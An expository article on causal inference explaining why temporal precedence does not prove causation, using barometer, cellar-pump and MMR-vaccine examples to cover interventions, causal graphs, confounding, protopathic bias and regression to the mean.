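# Why temporal order does not establish causation, and how causes are found instead

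## What it means for one event to cause another

Causal inference is the part of statistics and philosophy that deals with telling causes apart from things that merely happen together or one after the other. Many of its problems begin when a person sees a series of events and wants to know whether each caused the next. Temporal precedence, meaning that one event happens before another, is part of the evidence for causation but does not establish it. Someone who concludes that A caused B only because B came after A commits the post hoc fallacy, named after the Latin *post hoc, ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this".

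Philosophers often illustrate the problem with a barometer. Air pressure drops over a town, the needle of a barometer falls, and a few hours later a storm arrives. The drop in pressure causes both the needle's fall and the storm. Because the needle falls first, its fall is easily mistaken for a cause of the storm, but the drop in pressure would produce the storm even if nobody in the town owned a barometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits the example to a 1969 paper by Jeffrey and uses it against David Hume's definition of a cause, which is the best known.

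### Hume's definition

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume looked for the power by which one event produces another and found only succession: "One event follows another; but we never can observe any tie between them" (Standard Ebooks edition). He therefore defined a cause as "an object, followed by another", where every object similar to the first is followed by one similar to the second. Philosophers call accounts of this kind regularity theories.

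Suppose that every drop in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and brings a storm, and that nothing else lowers the reading. A storm then follows every fall in the reading, so a simple regularity theory wrongly implies that the barometer's fall causes the storm. The theory also excludes real causes, such as smoking as a cause of lung cancer, because many smokers never develop the disease.

Hume followed his definition with what he presented as a rewording: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." This is a different definition. The barometer case meets the regularity condition but not this one, because jamming the needle would not have prevented the storm. The definitions statisticians now use are much closer to the second definition than to the first.

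### A difference made by an intervention

On these definitions, B causes C if changing B through an intervention would change C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes causes on this view as handles for manipulating their effects. An intervention sets B from outside, so that B's usual causes no longer determine its value. *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) gives the example of building an airtight box around the barometer and forcing it to show a chosen pressure.

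The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such an intervention as do(B). The expression P(C | do(B)) is the probability of C when someone makes B happen, while P(C | B) is the probability of C when someone merely observes that B happened. B has a causal effect on C if P(C | do(B)) differs from P(C | do(not B)).

Not every way of moving the needle will serve. The philosophers Woodward and Hitchcock set four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists in its entry on manipulability. Applied to the barometer, they come to this:

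- The intervention alone decides where the needle stands.
- It has no other route to the weather. Giving a patient a pill can speed recovery through a placebo effect, even when the drug itself does nothing.
- Nothing that affects the weather by another route influences the intervention. An experimenter who checks the air pressure and pushes the needle down on low-pressure days will see storms follow the pushes and learn nothing from it.
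- The other causes of storms stay as they were.

If a coin toss decides when to push the needle, the pushes are unrelated to the pressure, which is why randomised experiments can reveal the effect of do(B).

All four conditions rely on causal notions, and critics have long complained that such a definition is circular. It doesn't explain causation in terms of anything else, but the circularity does little harm when the aim is to find causes. To check the conditions, one needs to know what causes the intervention and what else it affects, but not whether B causes C. If one had to know that beforehand, nobody could learn about causes by experiment.

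Statisticians often express the same idea through potential outcomes. Each day has two of them: C(1), which is 1 if a storm would come with the needle forced down and 0 if not, and C(0), the same for a needle held up. The causal effect of the needle on that day is C(1) − C(0). Nobody can observe both, because on any one day the needle is either down or up. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give this its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference, and explain the usual way round it, which is to estimate an average over many cases:

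average effect = E[C(1) − C(0)] = P(C | do(B)) − P(C | do(not B))

For the barometer, the two potential outcomes are the same every day, so the average effect is zero. The do notation belongs to a framework of structural equations, each of which gives a variable's value in terms of its causes. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that this framework and potential outcomes are formally equivalent under some common assumptions, so a result in one usually carries over to the other.

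Both need a supposed cause that is defined specifically enough to set. Wang and colleagues mention obesity as a standard example of a supposed cause that is not specific enough. A person can lose weight through diet, surgery or illness, and there is no reason to expect each to have the same effect on the heart. "The pump stops" is a better candidate, provided that the cellar ends up in the same condition whether someone pulls the plug or a fuse blows.

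### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes, and no loops. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the diagram includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. Pressure is a direct cause of a barometer needle's position only if the diagram has no variable for the mechanism inside the barometer.

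Three variables can form a few basic structures, for which Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, has everyday examples.

- In a chain, A causes B, which causes C. Exercise lowers cholesterol, and lower cholesterol reduces the risk of a heart attack. Cholesterol is here a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect.
- In a fork, one variable causes two others. Income affects both diet and exercise.
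- A collider is a variable that two others cause. Diet and exercise both affect body weight.

A confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause and the supposed effect, as income is in the fork. A researcher who suspected that poor diet makes people sedentary would find that the two occur together, but low income could explain why. In the barometer sequence, air pressure is the confounder of the needle's movement and the storm.

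These structures produce different patterns of conditional independence in data. Two variables are conditionally independent if they carry no information about each other once a third is known. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2025) defines X and Y as independent given Z when P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z). In a term introduced by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, Z then "screens off" X from Y. For example, air pressure screens off a barometer's needle from a storm, because a forecaster who already knows the pressure can't predict the storm any better by looking at the needle. The middle variable of a chain likewise screens off the two ends from each other.

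A collider, which is a common effect of two causes, behaves in the opposite way, because holding it fixed makes unrelated causes become associated. In another of Glymour's cases, gallbladder inflammation and severe diabetes both put people in hospital. Among inpatients, those with healthy gallbladders will tend to have worse diabetes, because they must have been admitted for some other reason.

### Seeing and doing

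To see how much P(C | B) and P(C | do(B)) can differ, suppose the pressure drops on half of all days. The barometer is unreliable, and its needle falls on 80% of the days with a drop and 20% of the days without one. Storms come on 70% of the days with a drop and 10% of the days without one, whatever the needle does.

Over 1,000 days, the needle falls on 500. The pressure has dropped on 400 of those days, and storms follow on 280 of them. On the other 100 days the pressure has not dropped, and storms follow on 10. In total, storms follow 290 of the 500 falls, or 58%. The needle stays up on the remaining 500 days. The pressure has dropped on 100 of these, with 70 storms, and has not dropped on 400, with 40 storms, for a total rate of 22%. Someone who watches only the needle and the sky will therefore find storms more than twice as common after a fall, which makes the needle useful for forecasting.

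Now someone forces the needle down every morning for 1,000 days. The pressure still drops on 500 of them and brings 350 storms, and the other 500 days bring 50. The total is 400 storms, or 40%. Forcing the needle up every morning gives 40% as well. The two calculations differ only in their weights:

P(C | B) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

P(C | do(B)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

When an observer sees the needle fall, the probability of a drop in pressure rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability stays at 0.5 if the observer pushed the needle down, because the needle's movement then gives no information about the pressure.

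Wang and colleagues give the general rule for interventions. In the barometer graph, the probability of any combination of events is the product P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A), with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. Intervening on B removes the factor P(B | A), sets B to the chosen value, and leaves the other factors unchanged. In the graph, this erases every arrow that points into B. The rule assumes that the other mechanisms don't change, which is a safe assumption for a storm but less safe for people, since a patient who knows that treatment has begun may behave differently.

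The gap can be much wider than 18 points. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof for the extreme case, in which a common cause with probability p completely determines both X and Y. Observing X then makes Y certain, while forcing X leaves the probability of Y at p. If p is 1%, the gap is 99 points.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, concludes that passive observation alone cannot answer questions about interventions, "regardless of how big the data". His example is a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. Old sales figures may mislead it, because the reasons for past price rises may also have affected sales. Observation alone would not have been enough to calculate the 40% either. A patient observer could collect every number used, but the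 calculation also required the graph, in particular the knowledge that no arrow runs from the needle to the storm.

### A sequence with the same numbers and a real cause

In the second example, a house has a pump in its cellar. The mains voltage drops (A), the pump stops (B), and the cellar floods (C). The voltage drops on half of all days, as the pressure did in the first example, and the pump stops on 80% of the days with a drop and 20% of the days without. This time B causes C. The cellar floods on 58% of the days when the pump stops and 22% of the days when it runs, and the voltage affects flooding only through the pump.

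| How often C follows | Barometer (storm) | Cellar (flood) |
|---|---|---|
| B happens by itself | 58% | 58% |
| B does not happen | 22% | 22% |
| Someone forces B | 40% | 58% |
| Someone prevents B | 40% | 22% |

An observer of only B and C can see just the upper two rows, which are identical in both cases, as is the order of events. Anyone who wants to act needs the lower two rows. A backup battery that keeps the pump running cuts floods from 40% of days to 22%, while gluing the barometer's needle in place prevents no storms. An observer who also had records of A could tell the two cases apart by testing for conditional independence.

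The chance of a flood is 58% whether we observe that the pump has stopped or switch it off ourselves, because no confounder affects both the pump and flooding in this house. If heavy rain both lowered the voltage and filled the cellar, it would cause some of the floods that followed a stopped pump, and 58% would overstate the chance of a flood when someone switches the pump off on an ordinary day.

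### Kinds of event and single occurrences

"Pump failures cause floods" is a claim about kinds of event, and it can be true even when "Tuesday's pump failure caused Tuesday's flood", a claim about one occurrence, is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on probabilistic causation calls the first general causation and the second actual causation. In its example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits while Billy's misses. Billy's throw raises the probability that the bottle will break, and throws like it do break bottles, but it does not cause this bottle to break.

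The probabilities under do(B) describe kinds of events. To decide whether the pump's stopping caused the flood on Tuesday, we need to know whether the cellar would have stayed dry if the pump had kept running, given that the pump did stop and the cellar did flood. Pearl points out that civil courts ask this kind of question when they require that the injury would more likely than not have been avoided but for the defendant's action.

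Suppose that stopping the pump never prevents a flood. Then, out of 100 days, the cellar would flood on 22 whatever the pump does, and on another 36 only if the pump stops. If the pump stopped on all 100 days, there would be 58 floods, of which 36, or 62%, would not have happened had it kept running. That is enough for the court. Without the assumption, the same frequencies are compatible with any figure from 62% to 100%. Even a perfect experiment would not narrow this range, because the answer depends on which values of C(1) and C(0) occur together on the same day, and nobody ever observes both.

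Wang and colleagues give a starker example from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin toss, and you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is as good as calling tails, so the choice has no effect on average, but on that toss calling tails would have won you $10,000.

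## What the order of events rules out and what it leaves open

If causes come before their effects, the order A, B, C rules out B causing A and C causing either A or B. It doesn't show that any of these events caused another. We can measure how much the order settles by comparing the number of possible causal graphs before and after we know it.

### Counting the possible graphs

In a causal diagram of three events, each pair has either no arrow or an arrow in one of two directions. Three pairs with three options each give 27 diagrams. Two of these contain a loop, from A to B to C and back to A or the reverse, which a causal graph can't have. That leaves 25, the number Cooper and Herskovits (1992) give in *A Bayesian method for the induction of probabilistic networks from data*.

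Once we know the order, each pair of events has either an arrow from the earlier event to the later one or no arrow. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible graphs, including the chain and the fork from A, which is the graph of the barometer. "A caused B and B caused C" is true in only two of the eight, the chain and the graph in which A also affects C directly.

For n events in a known order, there are 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 possible causal graphs. With ten events, knowing the order reduces the number of possible graphs from about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ to 35 trillion, or about one in 120,000.

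These counts assume that no two events share a cause outside the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws such a hidden common cause as a double-headed arrow. Each of the three pairs may have a double-headed arrow, with or without an ordinary arrow, so the 8 graphs become 8 × 8 = 64. The order of events rules out none of the hidden causes, because a hidden cause can come before both its effects. Data on how often the events occur together can narrow the list. If there are no hidden common causes, order and data together can single out one graph under a few further assumptions.

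### How much evidence the order gives

The order of events is also evidence about which of the eight graphs is right, because that order is more likely under some graphs than under others. Statisticians measure the strength of this evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

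Suppose all three events occur, no two at the same moment, and the delays are exchangeable, meaning that we have no reason to expect one to be shorter than another. We can then treat every order that a graph allows as equally likely. A chain allows only the order A, B, C. In a fork from A, A comes first but B and C can follow in either order, so the chance of seeing A, B, C is one half. Three unrelated events can occur in six orders, so the chance is one sixth.

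| Arrows in the graph | Orders allowed | Chance of A, B, C | Chain favoured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1/6 | 6 to 1 |
| A → B only | 3 | 1/3 | 3 to 1 |
| A → C only | 3 | 1/3 | 3 to 1 |
| B → C only | 3 | 1/3 | 3 to 1 |
| A → B and A → C (fork) | 2 | 1/2 | 2 to 1 |
| A → C and B → C (collider) | 2 | 1/2 | 2 to 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| A → B and B → C (chain) | 1 | 1 | |

Someone who gave all 25 graphs equal probability would raise the probability of the chain from 4% to 24% after seeing the order. Few real sequences justify starting the chain as high as 4%. A person who picks three events from a day's news should think they are far more likely to be unrelated. If the odds in favour of no relation were 1,000 to 1, the order A, B, C would reduce them only to about 167 to 1.

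Repetition helps distinguish a chain from a fork if the delays vary independently each time. If a fork were equally likely to produce B or C first, ten sequences with B first would favour the chain by 1,024 to 1. But the two orders are rarely equally likely. If a fork produces B before C with probability q, each sequence with B first favours the chain by only 1/q to 1, so at q = 0.9, ten of them favour it by less than 3 to 1.

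For the barometer, q is practically 1, because the needle responds to a drop in pressure long before a storm arrives. The order A, B, C is then as probable under the fork as under the chain, so the ratio is 1, and observing a thousand more storms would not change it.

Finding that a supposed cause came after its effect can be more informative than finding that it came before. If the cellar was already under water when the pump stopped, the pump's stopping did not start that flood. This does not refute the general claim that pump failures cause floods, since this cellar sometimes floods while the pump is running.

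*Time in Causal Structure Learning* (Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2018) uses the same logic in a model of how to judge the causal structure of a device whose three parts light up one after another. Its "order model" divides probability equally among the patterns that each structure allows. Because the model counts ties, a fork from A allows three patterns (B first, C first, or both together), and the order favours the chain by 3 to 1. That figure is closer for records that give only the date, where ties are common, but 2 to 1 is more realistic for records accurate to the millisecond, where ties hardly ever occur.

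The lengths of the delays can support a different causal structure from the one the order suggests. In one of their examples, the parts of a device light up in the same order twelve times. The last part always comes on about two seconds after the first, while the timing of the middle part varies widely. In a chain, the second delay would have to shrink by as much as the first grew each time. A fork needs no such coincidence, so the timings favour the fork even though the order favours the chain. This inference fails if someone has designed the middle part to compensate for delays. If the cellar always flooded six hours after the voltage dropped, no matter when the pump stopped, its owner would have reason to doubt that the pump mattered.

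### Reichenbach's and Suppes's definitions

Since order alone can't separate a chain from a fork, some philosophers combined it with probabilities. Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* (1956) contains the first fully developed theory of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this definition, B is a cause of C if and only if:

- B occurs before C.
- B raises the probability of C, so that P(C | B) is greater than P(C | not B).
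- No event that occurs earlier than B, or at the same time as B, screens B off from C.

Patrick Suppes arrived independently at an equivalent definition in 1970.

The definition needs its condition about time because if one event raises the probability of another, the second also raises the probability of the first. In the barometer example, storms come on 400 of 1,000 days, and the needle has fallen on 290 of those (72.5%). It has fallen on 210 of the 600 days without a storm (35%). The storm therefore raises the probability of the needle's fall, and without the condition about time it would be a candidate cause of a fall that happened hours earlier.

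The needle meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the earlier drop in pressure screens it off from the storm. The pump passes because, even among days with the same voltage, floods are more common when it stops.

The third condition leaves out later events because counting them would rule out some real causes. A drop in voltage raises the chance of a flood from about 29% to 51%, but only by stopping the pump. If later events counted, the pump's failure would screen off the voltage drop and disqualify it as a cause.

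The words "no event" make the definition hard to apply in practice. An observer can check only the earlier events on record, so a pass is always provisional. Papineau (2022) points out in *The Statistical Nature of Causation* that the definition also has trouble when two events share two common causes, because neither cause fully screens one event off from the other.

The second condition can exclude real causes too. Suppose that smokers mostly live in the country and that city air is an even stronger cause of lung cancer than smoking. Smokers may then have less lung cancer than non-smokers overall, even though smoking raises the risk in both the country and the city. Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms noticed this problem at about the same time. Cartwright proposed that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context, which here means both in the country and in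 the city. But choosing the contexts requires knowing what else causes the effect, so the definition no longer explains causation purely in terms of time and probability.

### Whether time belongs in the definition

Reichenbach and Suppes were in a long tradition of building temporal order into the definition of causation. Karimi (2010), in *A Brief Introduction to Temporality and Causality*, attributes three conditions to Hume: the cause comes first, cause and effect are next to each other in space and time, and neither occurs without the other. Day and night meet all three, though neither causes the other. The economist Clive Granger also included temporal order in his definition, which is based on whether past values of one series improve predictions of another.

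The objection to all of these is that they assume what a theory of causation ought to explain. If "cause" partly means "earlier event", causes come before their effects by definition, and there is nothing left to discover about why they do.

Reichenbach took this point seriously and also looked for the direction of causation in probabilities. When one event screens off two others from each other, the three form a fork. The fork is "open to the future" if the screening event comes first and no later event also screens off the other two. In one such fork, the drop in pressure screens off the needle's fall from the storm. Our world contains many forks open to the future and few or none open to the past. Reichenbach proposed that causes run towards effects in whichever direction has more open forks.

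Papineau (1978), in *Salmon, Statistics, and Backwards Causation*, starts from a similar observation. Holding an earlier event fixed often removes an association between two later ones, but holding a later event fixed never removes an association between two earlier ones. For example, people who smoke are more likely to drink, and this remains true both among those who later die of heart failure and among those who don't. If later events caused earlier ones, we would expect holding a later event fixed to remove some associations between earlier events. Papineau concludes that backward causation is conceivable but doesn't happen.

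Papineau argues that correlations can reveal causal order without information about when events happened. In one example, private schooling is correlated with good exam results, but the correlation disappears once parental income is held fixed. Income might cause both, or it might be an intermediate step in a causal chain between them, running in either direction. If there are two more variables, one correlated only with the type of school and the other only with exam results, then the usual assumptions linking correlations to causes leave only the common-cause explanation. Papineau expects that causes identified this way will always precede their effects, which would make temporal precedence a finding about the world and not part of the meaning of "cause".

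Papineau acknowledges that the extra variables may not exist. Researchers can sensibly assume that exam results did not cause earlier schooling, and someone with only three events to go on has little choice but to make that kind of assumption. The philosophical argument is about why the order of events is informative, and it does not change the eight graphs.

Pearl's more practical reason for leaving time out of causal graphs is that relying on it excludes any case in which the order of events is not well defined. A survey that asks people about their income and health in the same interview may be such a case.

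### Aspirin and headaches

Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025) reply in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* that leaving time out also has a drawback, because it makes the graph ambiguous (a DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is the technical name for a causal graph). They use a textbook example with an arrow from aspirin to headache, which means that taking aspirin changes whether someone has a headache later. The graph has no arrow in the other direction, yet headaches are a common reason for taking aspirin.

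The meaning of the missing arrow depends on whether the graph specifies times. If the graph is about aspirin at noon and a headache at one o'clock, the arrow from headache to aspirin is missing because the headache came later and can't have caused the aspirin. This doesn't tell us whether headaches lead people to take aspirin. If the graph is about aspirin and headaches in general, leaving out that arrow means claiming that headaches don't lead people to take aspirin, which is false.

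Attaching dates to the variables removes the difficulty. Aspirin at noon affects the headache at one, which affects whether the person takes aspirin at two. But the day's total aspirin and total headaches affect each other, which makes a loop. Reisach and colleagues point out that, if causes precede effects, a loop between two variables is possible only when at least one of them covers more than one moment. They therefore distinguish two reasons why a graph may have no loop. Either the dates prevent one, because the last moment of one variable comes before the first moment of the other, or one variable never affects the other, whatever the dates. Power cuts, for example, never cause solar flares, though solar flares can cause power cuts.

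This argument assumes that causes precede effects, so it won't persuade anyone who wants that principle explained. It is still sound advice about data, because nobody can say what an arrow to or from a variable means without knowing which moments the variable covers.

### Simultaneous and backward causation

A few cases don't fit the assumption that causes come first. Karimi mentions the force on an object and its acceleration, which Newton's second law relates at the same instant. Temporal order can't show which of the two is the cause, and Reichenbach's definition rules out causation between them because it requires the cause to be earlier.

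Fernandes reports in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Causation* that some philosophers defend backward causation in quantum mechanics but have not won wide support. Even they usually accept that causes precede their effects among large-scale events. With pumps, storms and headaches, an observer can safely rule out the later event as a cause of the earlier one.

### Checking the order itself

Before using the order, an observer should check that it is right. Records usually show when an event was detected, which may be long after it happened. A water sensor mounted ten centimetres above the cellar floor responds only when the water reaches it, and a doctor may diagnose a disease years after it began. The order can also depend on which moment counts as the event. "The cellar floods" could mean the first trickle or ankle-deep water, and the pump may have stopped between the two. A claim about what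 started the flood should use the time of the first trickle.

A good precaution is to replace each recorded time with the earliest and latest times the event could have happened. If the owner found the cellar dry at eight on Monday morning and wet at eight on Tuesday morning, the flood began sometime in those 24 hours. A pump that stopped at eleven on Monday night may have stopped before or after the flood began. The order is certain only if the latest possible time for one event is before the earliest possible time for the other.

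Clock error can also leave the order of two events uncertain. Suppose the pump's log records a stop at 14:05, a separate sensor first detects water at 14:12, and each clock may be wrong by up to ten minutes either way. The pump may have stopped as late as 14:15, and the water may have arrived as early as 14:02. The recorded times would have to be more than twenty minutes apart to settle the order.

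Errors in dating also weaken the likelihood ratios. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the records show B and C the wrong way round. A chain then produces the recorded order A, B, C 80% of the time, while a fork with exchangeable delays still produces it half the time, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.6. A recorded reversal no longer rules out the chain, but it favours the fork by 2.5 to 1, because the fork produces it 50% of the time and the chain 20%. When a supposed effect is recorded before its cause, the observer should therefore suspect the dates as well as the causal claim.

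More data reduces the effect of random errors but not of constant ones. A sensor that always responds half an hour late can produce the same wrong order every time. Comparing the two clocks directly, or pouring water on the cellar floor and timing the sensor, would reveal the delay.

Variables that summarise a period may have no single place in the order of events. "Smoking" in studies of lung cancer describes years of behaviour, and monthly economic figures can hide which of two changes came first. In an example from Reisach and colleagues, a bad night can lead someone to drink more coffee the next day, and the coffee can then spoil later nights. Average sleep over the whole period is both a cause and an effect of the coffee. Splitting it into sleep before and after the coffee restores a clear order. It also shows that earlier sleep may be a confounder, since it can affect both the coffee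 and later sleep.

Failing to split such a variable can even produce an arrow that points backward in time. In another of their examples, a person takes aspirin at hour 0, which cures a headache at hour 2. A headache at hour 8 keeps the person away from work at hour 10. If a researcher averages the two headaches, the average will be associated with both the aspirin and the absence, while the aspirin and the absence are unrelated to each other. The average then looks like a collider, a common effect of the aspirin and the absence. A standard algorithm for causal discovery, which infers causal graphs from data, would draw an arrow from the absence at hour 10 to headaches that had already ended.

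## How an event can come first without being a cause

After checking the order of events, an observer lists the other ways that order could have come about. Six are common, and all of them could occur in the cellar.

| Rival explanation | In the cellar |
|---|---|
| Coincidence | The pump often stops and the cellar often floods, so one sometimes follows the other by chance. |
| Common cause with unequal delays | A storm knocks out the pump at once. Hours later the river bursts its banks and would have filled the cellar anyway. |
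| Anticipation | The owner hears a flood warning and switches the pump off to protect the motor. |
| Early symptoms | Water seeps in unnoticed and stops the motor before anyone sees a flood. |
| Regression to the mean | The owner replaces the pump after the wettest month in years, and the next month is drier. |
| Selection | An insurer hears about pump failures only when a flood follows. |

### Coincidence

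In a large population, some people will fall ill shortly after almost any event. The expected number is:

expected cases = number of people × yearly rate × length of the window in years

Suppose a million people receive a vaccine, and 50 in every 100,000 people develop a certain condition each year. Even if the vaccine is harmless, we should expect about 41 new cases (1,000,000 × 0.0005 × 30/365) in the 30 days after vaccination, the same number as in any other 30 days.

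If the cases are coincidental, the observed number should be close to the expected one. Such counts vary by chance by roughly the square root of the expected number, here 6.4, so anything from 28 to 54 cases would be unremarkable. A vaccine that doubled the risk would produce about 82 cases and be easy to detect, but a 10% increase in risk would add only four, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

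For vaccination campaigns, health authorities calculate how many people would fall ill soon after vaccination by coincidence. Guillain-Barré syndrome, for example, is a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. In *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013) estimated that 7.71 cases would occur within six weeks among 10 million vaccinated people, even if the vaccine caused none. In *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario*, Deeks, Lim and colleagues (2011) estimated both the background cases for a 2009 influenza campaign and the additional cases to expect if the vaccine did raise the risk. With both numbers, health authorities can tell in advance whether a campaign is large enough to reveal an increased risk.

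An excess of cases after vaccination sometimes reflects a real risk. *Safety of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Taiwan* notes that the 1976 swine flu vaccine was associated with an increased risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. But an excess can also come from using the wrong background rate. Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, is about four times as common in people over 65 as in children, so comparing elderly vaccine recipients with the rate for the whole population would make a harmless vaccine look dangerous.

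*Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* measured how often this comparison goes wrong. Without adjustment, the comparison missed fewer than 10% of real effects, but its false alarm rate reached 100% in some scenarios. Adjusting for age and sex, and measuring the background rate around a visit to a doctor, reduced the false alarm rate to around 50%. An excess over the background rate is therefore a reason to investigate further, but weak evidence of harm by itself.

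### The MMR vaccine and autism

In 1998 *The Lancet* published a report, which it later retracted, on 12 children with developmental disorders, eight of whom had autism. The report suggested that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, had damaged their intestines and then their brains. *Vaccine Safety* points out that the report did not properly compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children. The report's only evidence of a link was that the children had received the vaccine around the time of their diagnosis. Because autism symptoms tend to appear at about the age when children receive the vaccine, many such cases would occur even if the vaccine and autism were unrelated.

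*Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), a Danish study of 657,461 children, found that doctors diagnosed autism at a rate of 129.7 per 100,000 children a year. At that rate, a million children would receive about 107 diagnoses in any 30-day period. The true number for the month after vaccination will be different, because diagnoses are not spread evenly over childhood, but a dozen cases in that month are not evidence that the vaccine causes autism.

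The study also made the comparison that was missing in 1998, between vaccinated and unvaccinated children. After adjusting for differences such as age and sex, it found that vaccinated children received a diagnosis at 93% of the rate of unvaccinated children, a hazard ratio of 0.93. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 1.02, so the data are hard to reconcile with an average increase of more than 2% in the rate of diagnosis.

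An average could hide harm to a few susceptible children, so the researchers looked separately at children with autistic siblings or other risk factors, and at particular periods after vaccination. They found no consistent increase in autism in any of these groups or periods. CIDRAP's *No link between MMR vaccination before age 2 and autism* describes a larger University of Washington study, published in 2026, of the health records of more than 2.5 million American children. That study found no association between autism and a first MMR dose before age two.

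Fombonne and Chakrabarti tested the timing more directly in a 2001 study, which *Does Vaccination Increase the Risk of Autism Spectrum Disorder?* summarises. Some autistic children regress, losing skills they had already learned. If the vaccine triggered this, regression should have become more common after its introduction, and parents of children who regressed should have become worried sooner after vaccination than parents of autistic children who did not. The rate of regression was 18.4% before the vaccine's introduction and 15.6% after. Parents first became concerned an average of 248 days after vaccination if their child regressed and 272 days if not. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

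### A common cause with unequal delays

A common cause often produces one of its effects sooner than the other, as in the barometer example. Smoking can stain a person's fingers within weeks and cause lung cancer decades later. The stains therefore come before the cancer without contributing to it.

Orders for new equipment tend to rise and fall before the economy as a whole. Friedman and Schwartz (1965) note in *Money and Business Cycles* that something else may affect both investment decisions and spending, but affect the decisions first, so the timing does not establish that investment drives the business cycle.

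The best way to recognise a common cause is to find cases where the earlier event happened for an unrelated reason. Dye, for example, can stain the fingers of people who have never smoked. If those people have no more lung cancer than their neighbours, the stains are probably harmless. Comparing smokers with and without stains helps too, since a smoker who scrubs them off every evening is still at risk.

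### Anticipation

People often act because they expect something to happen, so their action comes before the event that prompted it. In the United States, the money supply rises every December and falls in January. HET Website's *The Money-Income Causality Debate* attributes this remark to the economist Nicholas Kaldor: "At last, I have discovered the cause of Christmas!" The money supply rises because people are preparing for Christmas, so the rise comes first without causing the holiday.

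People withdraw cash before Christmas because they expect it, so no cause has to work backward in time. The calendar causes both the expectation and the holiday. Anticipation is therefore a case of common cause, in which the cause produces one of its two effects by leading people to predict the other.

An observer can detect anticipation by looking at forecasts that turned out to be wrong. A town that stacks sandbags after every flood warning will also stack them after false alarms, when no flood follows, but not before a flood that nobody predicted. The time between the reaction and the event is another clue, because people can't react to an event earlier than they can foresee it. Cagan (1989), in *Money-Income Causality*, accepts that share prices can move before the economic events responsible for the change, but expects such leads to be short because economic forecasts are so poor. Christmas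 is easier to predict, so shops can prepare for it many months ahead.

Anticipation can also make a useful measure look harmful. If a town brings out its sandbags only when it expects a severe flood, the floods that follow will be worse than average, even though the sandbags reduce the damage.

### Treatment of early symptoms

Many diseases begin long before a doctor diagnoses them. If the early symptoms lead people to take a drug, the drug comes before the diagnosis and can look like the cause of the disease. Epidemiologists call this protopathic bias.

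A remedy can be strongly associated with a later diagnosis of a disease it does not cause. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 100,000 have an undiagnosed stomach cancer, which doctors will find within a year. Of these, 60 take an indigestion remedy for the pain it causes, as do 5% of everyone else for other reasons. The remedy does not cause cancer.

| | People | Diagnosed within a year | Rate |
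|---|---|---|---|
| Take the remedy | 5,055 | 60 | 1.19% |
| Do not take it | 94,945 | 40 | 0.04% |

People who take the remedy are 28 times as likely to be diagnosed with the disease. The association is strongest among people who have only just started taking it, which suggests that early symptoms led them to take it. Researchers often check for this by ignoring any use of the remedy in the last year or two before diagnosis. If the association disappears, early symptoms are a likely explanation. The ignored period has to be longer than the time the disease can cause symptoms before it is diagnosed, and the method will miss any real effect the remedy has within that period.

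This bias can also arise when people stop doing something. Someone with undiagnosed heart disease may get out of breath and give up running, which makes inactivity look more dangerous than it is.

According to UC Davis Health (2026), the brain differences seen in autism are present by six months of age, well before children receive the MMR vaccine. A diagnosis after vaccination therefore doesn't show that the autism began after vaccination.

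It could also bias the results in the other direction. If parents who notice early signs of autism put off vaccination, more autistic children will be unvaccinated, and the vaccine will look safer than it is. The Danish study adjusted for autism in siblings, which is one reason parents might avoid the vaccine, but that would not fully correct for parents' reactions to the child's own symptoms. The findings on regression help here because they come from comparisons among autistic children, so a shortage of autistic children in the vaccinated group would matter less.

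### Regression to the mean

People tend to act when things are at their worst. Patients see a doctor when their pain is most severe, and companies replace managers after a terrible year. Things often improve afterwards whatever anyone does, because extreme results are usually due in part to temporary conditions. This is called regression to the mean.

Suppose people have their blood pressure measured twice, and the two sets of readings have the same average and spread and a correlation of 0.6. We can express each reading as the number of standard deviations from the average, which is called z. If the readings follow a bell curve, then:

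expected second z = correlation × first z = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

People who were 2 standard deviations above average the first time will therefore average 1.2 standard deviations above it the second time, even without treatment. If the average is 130 and the standard deviation is 15, a group with first readings of 160 will average 148 at the next visit. If a doctor gave them all a useless pill after the first reading, about 84% would still have a lower reading the second time.

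A clinic is more likely to treat everyone with a reading above 160 than only those at exactly 160. These patients' first readings would average about 166 and their second about 151, a fall of about 14 points when calculated from the unrounded averages.

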